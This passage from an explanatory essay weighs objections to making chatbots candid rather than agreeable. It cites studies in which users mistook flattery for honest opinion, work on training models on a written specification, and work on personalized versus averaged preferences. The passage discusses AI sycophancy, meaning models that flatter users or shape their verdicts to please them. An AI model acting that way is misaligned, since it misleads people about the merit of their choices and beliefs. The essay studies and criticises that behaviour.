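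This objection is strong when people know what they are choosing, but often they don't. Participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments mistook flattery for an honest opinion, and the two chatbots in Liang and colleagues' shop seemed equally good until shoppers learned what they had bought. A company could respect both kinds of user by keeping the default candid and offering encouragement as a clearly described setting. The marathon runner could then choose encouragement, and the baker would get a candid assessment unless she asked for praise.

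Another objection is that a model that withholds agreement imposes its maker's values. There is good evidence that makers can do this. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, trained models on documents about a written specification of how they should behave, before the usual alignment training. Models that then received identical training could still adopt different values, depending on the specification. The same worry applies to Anthropic's figure of 38% for spirituality, because its classifier checked whether Claude gave praise in proportion to merit, and people disagree deeply about the merit of a belief that a dead parent is sending signs.

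Agreeing with everyone isn't neutral either, because the maker has still decided that the user's comfort matters more than her sister's side of the quarrel. Gârbacea (2026) makes a related point about averaging ratings in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*. If 60% of raters like direct answers and 40% prefer careful caveats, training on the average gives everyone directness. Gârbacea wants models to adapt to each person within safety limits that apply to all, and acknowledges that this could lock in people's values or help a model manipulate them. Adapting the tone and level of detail seems fairly safe, but tests of user profiles by Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that adapting the verdict would bring back the flattery.

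The complaint is weaker against some kinds of disagreement than others. When a model corrects a drug dose, the correction relies on evidence the user can check. Giving the same answer whether or not the user is angry doesn't require a view about how she should live. But telling her she was wrong to cut off her brother is a moral judgement, usually based on only her side of the story. In that case the model could point out which facts are missing, describe how the brother might see things, and still help her write the message she has decided to send.
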